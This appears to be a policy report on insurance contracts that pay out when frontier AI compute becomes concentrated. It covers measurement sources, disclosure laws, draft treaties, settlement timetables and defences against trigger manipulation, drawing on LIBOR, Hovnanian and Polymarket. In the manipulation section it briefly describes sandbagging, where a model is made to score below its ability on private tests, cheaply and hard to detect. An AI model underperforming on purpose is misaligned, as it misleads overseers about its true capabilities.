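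| Inspections in draft agreements | What the chips are doing | The agreement's own agency | No | Sites that nobody suspects, and countries that do not join |

CoreWeave's filings show how much a little disclosure helps. Before going public, the company reported having 250,000 AI chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. In 2025 it reported its capacity every quarter. From these figures, Epoch estimates that CoreWeave was running the equivalent of 781,000 H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 758,000 to 805,000, or about 3 per cent either way. As a check, Epoch calculated that a fleet of that size should have earned about $4.93 billion over the year, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

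A chip count in a company's filing may not be audited, because auditors sign off only on the accounts. The contract would have to require a separate check of the count.

Developers' own descriptions of their models are less helpful. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* looked for the training hardware of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose documents recorded the use of Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek has not mentioned them in its documents, although many reports say it trains on them too.

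Estimates of chip sales can also be checked against the supply of parts, since nobody can sell more chips than the available wafers, packaging and memory allow. Epoch AI estimates that supply and compares it with the parts its chip estimates would require. The comparison could expose an impossible figure, but it is not fully independent because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, any error in its sales estimates carries over into the calculation.

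#### What the law requires

California's law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They don't have to report how many chips they own or rent. Starting in 2027, a state department must review each year whether the law's definitions are still suitable, considering, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. An insurance contract's definitions need to be verifiable in the same way.

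New York's law will be more useful for a contract based on the number of developers. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large frontier developers operating in the state to file a disclosure statement. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, while listed ones need name only those who own at least half. The state will publish a list of the developers that file. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open.

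The ownership statements could help an agent decide whether two labs have the same controlling owner, if the state lets the agent see them. The published list would be a poor count of leading developers. It will include any company that passes the compute and revenue tests, even if its models are years behind. It will also leave out a lab that reaches the frontier with little revenue. The penalty for leaving false information uncorrected is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small compared with the payouts that might depend on that information.

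Illinois will require independent audits of safety compliance from 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These audits will not cover chip counts, but a developer that already has outside auditors might find it fairly cheap to have them certify its chip count too.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to measuring compute. Its rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, require developers to document the computing power they used to train a model and give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. An agent that could see these documents might rank labs by their largest training runs. The agent still could not calculate each lab's share of all compute, because the documents don't cover the compute used for failed experiments or for serving customers.

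#### Exports and smuggling

An export licence shows that a government has approved a sale, but the sale may not have happened. Nvidia had received US licences to sell its H200 chips to China but had shipped none by the end of its financial year in January 2026. An agent would need delivery records as well.

Smuggled chips don't appear in licence records. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch already includes these chips in the world total, because Nvidia sold them, but attributes them to other owners in its headline figures. Counting them as China's would raise the country's share of the world's compute from about 5 per cent to between 6.5 and 13 per cent. Smuggling is therefore a bigger problem for a contract based on countries' shares than for one based on US labs' shares.

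#### Registers and inspections

Two draft international agreements from 2025 contain the kind of chip register that an agent would want. Both are meant to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the subject. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025).

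Both would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Under the website's draft, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips, listing their location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. An international agency could station inspectors at the sites, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work to check what the operator had declared. These checks could show how much of a data centre each lab was using, which a list of owners cannot.

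If the agency suspected a hidden site, a majority of its 15-member council could order an inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. Scher and colleagues also propose using intelligence agencies, power-consumption data and whistleblowers to find chips.

A single secret data centre would probably not change whether a concentration contract pays out. Judging by CoreWeave's figures, a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, yet it would add less than 2 per cent to the five US labs' total. A large country that stayed outside the agreement would matter much more, because its whole stock of chips might be missing from the register. The website's draft would deny such countries new chips, but it could not make them report the ones they already had.

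Neither agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not exist. Both would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which the California law applies. If governments adopted either one, little frontier development would remain to insure against. Insurers and buyers could still set up a similar register without the ban, by paying developers to take part or persuading governments to require it. Under the website's draft, inspectors would protect commercial secrets by passing on only the information the treaty requires, and a contract could limit its auditors in the same way.

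### A workable settlement

The agent in the Jamaican hurricane bond confirmed the payout nine days after Hurricane Melissa's landfall. Measuring compute would take months. For a share measured on 31 December, the timetable might be:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 March | Labs and cloud companies give an independent auditor their chip counts and leases |
| 30 April | The auditor reports each lab's total to the agent in confidence |
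| 15 May | The agent publishes the largest share and declares whether it meets the trigger |
| 29 May | Last day for either party to appeal |
| 30 June | An expert panel decides any appeal, and the insurer pays |

The contract should name the agent and a replacement, and both should agree in writing before anyone pays a premium. The agent should not be a research group that has warned against financial uses of its data, though the agent could use that group's estimates as one source.

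The auditor's best check is to compare the records of both parties to each lease. If a lab reports renting 300,000 chips from a cloud company, the cloud company's records should show the same number. If they differ, the auditor can ask to see invoices. The public needs to know only the final share, so the labs would not have to reveal their chip counts to competitors.

Getting the labs to cooperate is harder, because they are not parties to the contract and have little reason to share their records with a foreign government's insurer. The buyer could offer to pay them, or a group of buyers could ask their governments to require the reports by law. If a lab still refused, the agent would use a published estimate chosen in advance. The contract would also name a second source, such as the lab's disclosed power capacity converted into H100 equivalents, in case the publisher stopped producing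 the first. Epoch already tests its figure for OpenAI in a similar way. For the end of 2025, it estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents from power capacity and 1.64 million from spending on cloud services. The two estimates were further apart for the end of 2024, when the one from spending was about a third higher.

Averaging several sources also reduces the error, unless they all repeat the same mistake. The average of three independent estimates, each with a standard error of 3 points, has a standard error of 1.7 points. If the estimate was 38 per cent, the chance that the true share exceeded 40 per cent would be 25 per cent with one source and 12 per cent with the average of three. If the sources shared some of their data and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would fall only to 21 per cent. Three websites that all rely on Epoch's data on chip sales would reduce the error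 very little.

An appeal should be possible if the agent has used the wrong document, made an arithmetical error or misapplied a definition, but not merely because a different method would have given a different answer. Otherwise the losing side would appeal every time. The website's draft treaty gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to respond, but sets no deadline for the council to settle the dispute. An insurance contract needs a deadline for settling appeals, and should require interest from the original payment date so that an insurer gains nothing by appealing to delay payment.

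## Can the trigger be protected from manipulation?

Checking the records prevents false figures, but it does not stop people from changing what the figures measure. For example, an auditor can correctly report that a lab was using 300,000 chips on 31 December, even if the lab rented a third of them that morning to change the result.

### Who gains from moving the figure

The buyer gains from a payout. If the buyer is a state with no AI labs of its own, it cannot raise the leader's share directly, but it could offer the leader cheap electricity or finance in return for growing past the threshold. The insurer, or the investors in a catastrophe bond, gain if the payout never comes, so they could lend money to a struggling lab to keep the number of leading developers from falling. The buyer would have little reason to complain if the lab recovered, because the competition it wanted would still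 exist, but it would have good reason if the lab closed a week after the measurement date.

A developer's incentive to manipulate the trigger depends on its stake in the contract. A leader that would owe the payout has a reason to look smaller, and a developer that would receive money has a reason to make the leader look bigger. Developers with no stake have neither reason unless someone pays them, though fear of antitrust action may already lead them to play down their size.

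If a betting site took bets on the same published share, outside traders could have more money at stake than the insurer and the buyer do.

### How each measure could be moved

| Measure | To bring about a payout | To prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of compute | Rent chips to the leading lab for the measurement date | Move the leader's chips to an affiliate that the contract treats as separate |
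| Number of leading developers | Merge two labs, or delay a follower's release | Split one lab into two, or keep a failing one open |
| Size of the lead | Delay the second-placed lab's release | Delay the leader's release, or have its model score below its ability |
| Failure of a shared provider | Prolong an outage past the waiting period | Restore a reduced service under the same name |
| Economic consequences | Bring several years' profits into one year | Leave profits with suppliers or partners |

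Some ways of manipulating the trigger cost a lab much more than others. A lab that delays a release loses customers to its rivals, so it would need a large reward to do this. Deliberately scoring below a model's ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, can cost almost nothing if the test is private and customers never see the result. It is also hard to detect, because outsiders don't know how well the model could have done.

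If a contract's payout depends on unemployment, the government that buys it may control the measure. Governments compile their own employment statistics, and a government could close a training scheme whose students it does not count as unemployed, which would raise the unemployment count while keeping it accurate.

Any interested party can also lobby the body that defines an index. New tests can change the results, and they partly explain why the gap between Western and Chinese models has widened on Artificial Analysis's index. A lab could press for tests that suit its models, and an insurer could press for a broader definition of a frontier developer. Such lobbying is difficult to forbid because the body needs advice from people who understand the models, many of whom work for the labs.

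### LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an average of large banks' estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from one another. According to City AM's *Libor*, it helped determine the value of about $400 trillion in contracts, including mortgages and bonds. The banks held many such contracts themselves. A bank that would gain from a lower rate could submit a lower estimate at no cost, because it did not have to borrow at the rate it submitted.

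In 2012 Barclays became the first of many banks that regulators fined for manipulating LIBOR, and the fines eventually totaled about $10 billion. A British review that year recommended that banks base their estimates on actual loans and keep records, and that manipulating a benchmark become a crime. Regulators later replaced LIBOR. It ended on 30 September 2024, according to *The end of LIBOR* (2024), a joint statement by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England.

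LIBOR's replacements use market data, so a bank can no longer move the rate just by submitting a different estimate. But the change took twelve years from the first fine. Investment Executive's *LIBOR finally put to rest* reports that regulators still warn that another group of dollar benchmarks, called credit-sensitive rates, could bring back many of LIBOR's risks.

A concentration contract should measure concentration using delivered chips and signed leases instead of the labs' own estimates. Manipulating the trigger would then at least require a real transaction, though that can cost little compared with the payout.

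### The Hovnanian default

A credit default swap is a contract that pays the buyer if a named company fails to pay its debts. In 2017 GSO, an investment firm owned by Blackstone, bought a large amount of this protection on Hovnanian, an American homebuilder that needed to refinance its debts. The plan appears in an opinion by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P. et al* (2018):

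1. GSO would lend to Hovnanian on unusually cheap terms.
2. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's own notes.
3. Hovnanian would deliberately miss a $1.04 million interest payment to that subsidiary, although it had the money.
4. The missed payment would exceed the swaps' $1 million trigger, and the sellers of protection would owe GSO.

The missed payment was too small to let Hovnanian's other lenders demand their money early. Hovnanian would also issue long-term bonds at a low interest rate, which would trade well below face value. The payout on the swaps depended on the price of the company's cheapest bond, so the plan would have increased the payout as well as setting off the trigger.

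Solus, a fund that had sold $260.5 million of protection, asked the court to stop the deal. The judge refused in January 2018, finding that Solus had not shown harm that money could not repair. A former head of ISDA, the association that writes the standard terms for these swaps, had testified that the market needed a clear rule and that banning arranged defaults would require inquiring into a company's intent. The judge thought ISDA could find a solution.

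Hovnanian missed the payment on 1 May. The two funds settled at the end of the month, and Hovnanian paid the interest before the grace period ran out. The company kept the cheap financing, according to Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Solus Settle Fight Over Hovnanian CDS Trade* (2018).

Both sides may have tried to influence the outcome by other means. Goldman Sachs had also sold protection on Hovnanian. In April the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) said arranged defaults might amount to manipulation. Euromoney's *Macaskill on markets* reports that many people at an ISDA conference suspected Goldman or other dealers of lobbying for that statement. Goldman would not discuss its dealings with regulators.

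Sellers of protection can also arrange events in their favor. Bloomberg describes a loan to the newspaper chain McClatchy. Market participants believed a hedge fund had designed the loan to benefit traders betting that the parent company would keep paying its debts. The equivalent for AI would be bond investors keeping a failing lab in business to avoid a payout.

### What changed after Hovnanian

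ISDA's *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement* lets the parties to a credit default swap specify that a missed payment counts only if it results from, or leads to, a deterioration in the company's finances. Evidence against a payout includes a deal whose essential purpose was to trigger the swaps, a debt held only by affiliates, and prompt payment after the grace period. The supplement also limits the use of bonds issued at a discount to inflate the payout.

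Under those rules, the Hovnanian plan would probably have failed. But the rules apply only to contracts that adopt them and deal with only one kind of scheme. In its *Update to June 2019 joint statement on opportunistic strategies*, the FCA welcomed the change but said it would leave many of the regulators' concerns unaddressed. Fletcher (2019), in *Engineered Credit Default Swaps*, also considered ISDA's proposal too narrow, because companies and traders can arrange to avoid a default as well as cause one.

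The new wording also makes a once clear-cut test depend more on the discretion of a committee of 15 banks and investment firms (Bartholomew, 2019, *CDS fix seeks support for January lift-off*). Members may have their own money at stake, so decisions need a supermajority. IFR's *Shrinking CDS committee sparks questions over US$9trn market's future* reports that several banks have left, which makes it harder to keep the committee balanced.

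A concentration contract could copy ISDA's rule and ignore any change in a lab's share that did not reflect a real change in its ability to develop AI. A panel would then have to judge whether a lease was genuine, and it would be hard to find members who understood frontier AI and had no ties to the labs, their investors or their competitors.

### What half a percentage point is worth

A sliding scale limits the cost of measurement errors and can also remove much of the temptation to manipulate the trigger, without anyone having to judge motives. If a contract instead has a single threshold and pays $100 million when the largest lab's share exceeds 45 per cent, a small change in that share can determine the whole payout. Somebody who can move the share by half a percentage point could raise it from 44.8 to 45.3 per cent, which would be worth the full $100 million.

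Now suppose the payout rises evenly from nothing at 35 per cent to $100 million at 55 per cent:

Payout = $100 million × (share − 35) ÷ 20

Each point is worth $5 million, so half a point is worth $2.5 million anywhere in that range. If the agent also averages the share over four quarters, a half-point change in one quarter moves the average by an eighth of a point and is worth $625,000. The manipulator would have to move the share by half a point in all four quarters to gain the full $2.5 million.

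Averaging protects a contract with a single threshold less. If the average is within an eighth of a point of 45 per cent, manipulating one quarter's figure can still decide whether the whole $100 million is paid. That will happen less often than it would without averaging, but the gain from manipulation is just as large.

Whether manipulation pays also depends on its cost. For the five US labs in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, half a point of their combined compute is about 31,000 H100 equivalents. If renting one costs $2 an hour, a price assumed for this example, moving that many from one lab to another for a day costs about $1.5 million:

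| | One measurement day | Average of four days, one manipulated | Average of four days, all manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renting | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Most it could gain with a single threshold | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Gain with a graduated payout | $2.5 million | $625,000 | $2.5 million |

In this example, renting is unprofitable only when the contract combines a graduated payout with an average. Even then the margin is thin, because the lab could use the rented chips and recover part of the cost. Averaging the lab's use over every day of the year would be much safer, because keeping the share half a point higher all year would cost more than $500 million for the same gain of $2.5 million.

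There is good evidence that averaging works. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines a contract on the betting site Polymarket that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over five minutes and nothing if it fell. After the contract launched in February 2026, net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds of each period. Part of the resulting price change reversed within seconds, which suggests that the traders were trying to move the price rather than acting on new information about Bitcoin.

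Dai and his co-authors looked more closely at the tenth of periods with the largest late bursts of trading. When the burst went against a side that had seemed 90 to 100 per cent certain to win, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in normal periods.

In August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon taken over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as far. Dai and colleagues had identified 921 accounts as manipulators. Those accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers chose the accounts for their earlier profits, some of which may have been luck. But luck does not explain why late bursts of trading against the favourite, which had won more often than usual before the change,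 stopped doing so afterwards.

Graduated payouts protect less against large changes. If labs with shares of 30 and 20 per cent merged, the largest share would rise to 50 per cent and the payout would rise from nothing to $75 million. Nobody would merge two leading labs for that sum, but labs that already planned to merge might do so a few weeks earlier if somebody paid them to.

The buyer also gives up some money at 46 per cent, where it would receive $55 million instead of $100 million. However, it would receive some money at 40 per cent, where the single threshold pays nothing. This arrangement is better suited to a government whose losses grow gradually than to one that needs a fixed sum to respond to a crisis.

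*The Intelligence Dividend* (Valenti, 2026) proposes a public royalty on AI with graduated rates like the Windfall Clause's. A firm would owe 1 per cent of any annual profits above a threshold of 0.25 per cent of world output, with higher rates on profits further above it, so a firm near the threshold would have little reason to hide additional profits.

### Betting on inside information

Some people could profit from the trigger without influencing it, because staff at a lab may know about a merger, a large lease or a new model weeks before the public does. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made over $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th.

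OpenAI fired an employee over prediction-market trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on events related to OpenAI, based on signs such as account age and bet size, though some of those traders may just have guessed well.

In May 2026, US authorities brought a case against a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million by betting on the company's unpublished list of the year's most popular searches, according to National Law Review's *Keeping Tabs*. People who check figures can also have inside knowledge. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) reports an alleged case at a major audit firm.

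US law covers only some of this trading. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that the CFTC must show a trader broke a duty to the source of the information. An engineer who bets on an employer's secret merger probably breaks that duty, but a company that bets on its own plans does not. Lying about those plans could still count as manipulation. Former congressman George Santos settled a case of this kind, in which the CFTC alleged that he bet on whether he would attend a speech and misled people about his intentions. Courts have not decided how far the CFTC can pursue bets made outside the United States.

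Insider trading would make concentration cover more expensive even if nobody manipulated the share, because investors who think the other side knows more than they do demand a higher return. The agent should therefore publish its figure to everyone at once, and the contract should ban the agent's and auditor's staff from betting on it. The labs would have to impose the same ban on their own employees.

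### Other defences and what they cost

Counting affiliates together stops a lab from manipulating the trigger by dividing its chips among subsidiaries. Valenti's proposed royalty on the electricity used by AI data centres above 25 megawatts would count affiliated sites as one, so an operator could not avoid it by building several 24.9-megawatt sites. The company that holds the electricity account would pay, regardless of who rents the chips. Valenti points out that nearly every company involved with one large site in Abilene, Texas, changed within two years, while the electricity meter stayed in place.

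A contract based on who uses the chips has to count tenants. Adding up affiliates' use is therefore not enough to prevent manipulation, because two unrelated companies could still agree on a one-day lease to manipulate the trigger. The contract could count only leases of at least six months, but this would exclude some genuine use.

Another defence is to exclude developers as beneficiaries, which New York's definition of insurance might require anyway. Excluding them as sellers too would rule out having the winning developer pay. Even a complete exclusion would not have stopped the Hovnanian plan, because Hovnanian held no credit default swaps. GSO held them and shared its expected profit with Hovnanian through the cheap loan. The contract would therefore also have to restrict deals between its parties and the developers, which would be awkward for a government that subsidises data centres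 or an investor that owns AI shares.

Requiring several conditions at once protects the insurer from manipulation more than it protects the buyer. If the contract pays only when a lab has both a 45 per cent share and a three-month lead, a buyer who wants to force a payout has to bring about both, while an insurer can block it by preventing either condition.

Combining the measures into one figure treats the two sides more equally, but the formula affects how far manipulation can move the payout. Suppose three measures imply payouts of $40 million, $50 million and $60 million. If somebody raises the highest to $90 million, the average rises from $50 million to $60 million, while the median stays at $50 million. If somebody instead raises the middle one by $3 million, the median rises by $3 million and the average by $1 million. *From Means to Medians* (2025), a study of price benchmarks, finds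 that the best formula depends on how the cost of manipulation is structured. The median is better if people can easily distort one measure by a large amount, and the average is better if they can make only small changes.

Choosing the measurement date at random discourages short rentals. If the agent draws one day from a 91-day quarter after the quarter has ended, a one-day rental has a 1 in 91 chance of affecting the result. In the earlier example, the expected gain is then at most $1.1 million with a single threshold, or about $27,000 with a graduated payout, both below the $1.5 million cost. But the labs would have to keep records for every day, and an ordinary fluctuation on the chosen day could change the payout. Averaging all 91 days would use the same records and avoid the fluctuation problem.

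Position limits cap how much any one party can gain. With the graduated payout and a single known measurement day, half a point is worth 2.5 per cent of the cover, so the $1.5 million rental stops being profitable if nobody holds more than about $60 million of cover. A state that expects to lose billions in tax revenue would find that limit far too low. The limit would also fail if traders could secretly hold more positions elsewhere. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) put off a decision on a rule that would have required holders of large security-based swap positions to disclose them.

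Penalties have to be large because regulators will not catch every manipulator. If they catch one in four, a fine has to exceed $400 million to deter someone who expects to gain $100 million. With the graduated payout, where the gain is $2.5 million, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

The law must also cover the conduct used to manipulate the trigger. Fletcher concluded in 2019 that arranged defaults probably did not violate US manipulation law, since the parties neither lied nor hid what they had to disclose. The SEC adopted a broader rule in 2023 for swaps based on securities, though the agency must still prove intent. Commissioner Peirce (2023) objected that the rule's ban on manipulation was overbroad and its scope ambiguous. A similar rule for AI concentration might make labs hesitate to rent chips they need.

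The parties could agree in the contract that a buyer who arranged the trigger would forfeit the payout. An insurer that owed $100 million would then have a strong reason to allege manipulation, and the outcome could depend on the buyer's intent, a question parametric insurance is supposed to avoid. The contract could discourage weak allegations by requiring the insurer to put the full payout in escrow first, prove its case by a fixed date, and pay the buyer's legal costs if it failed.
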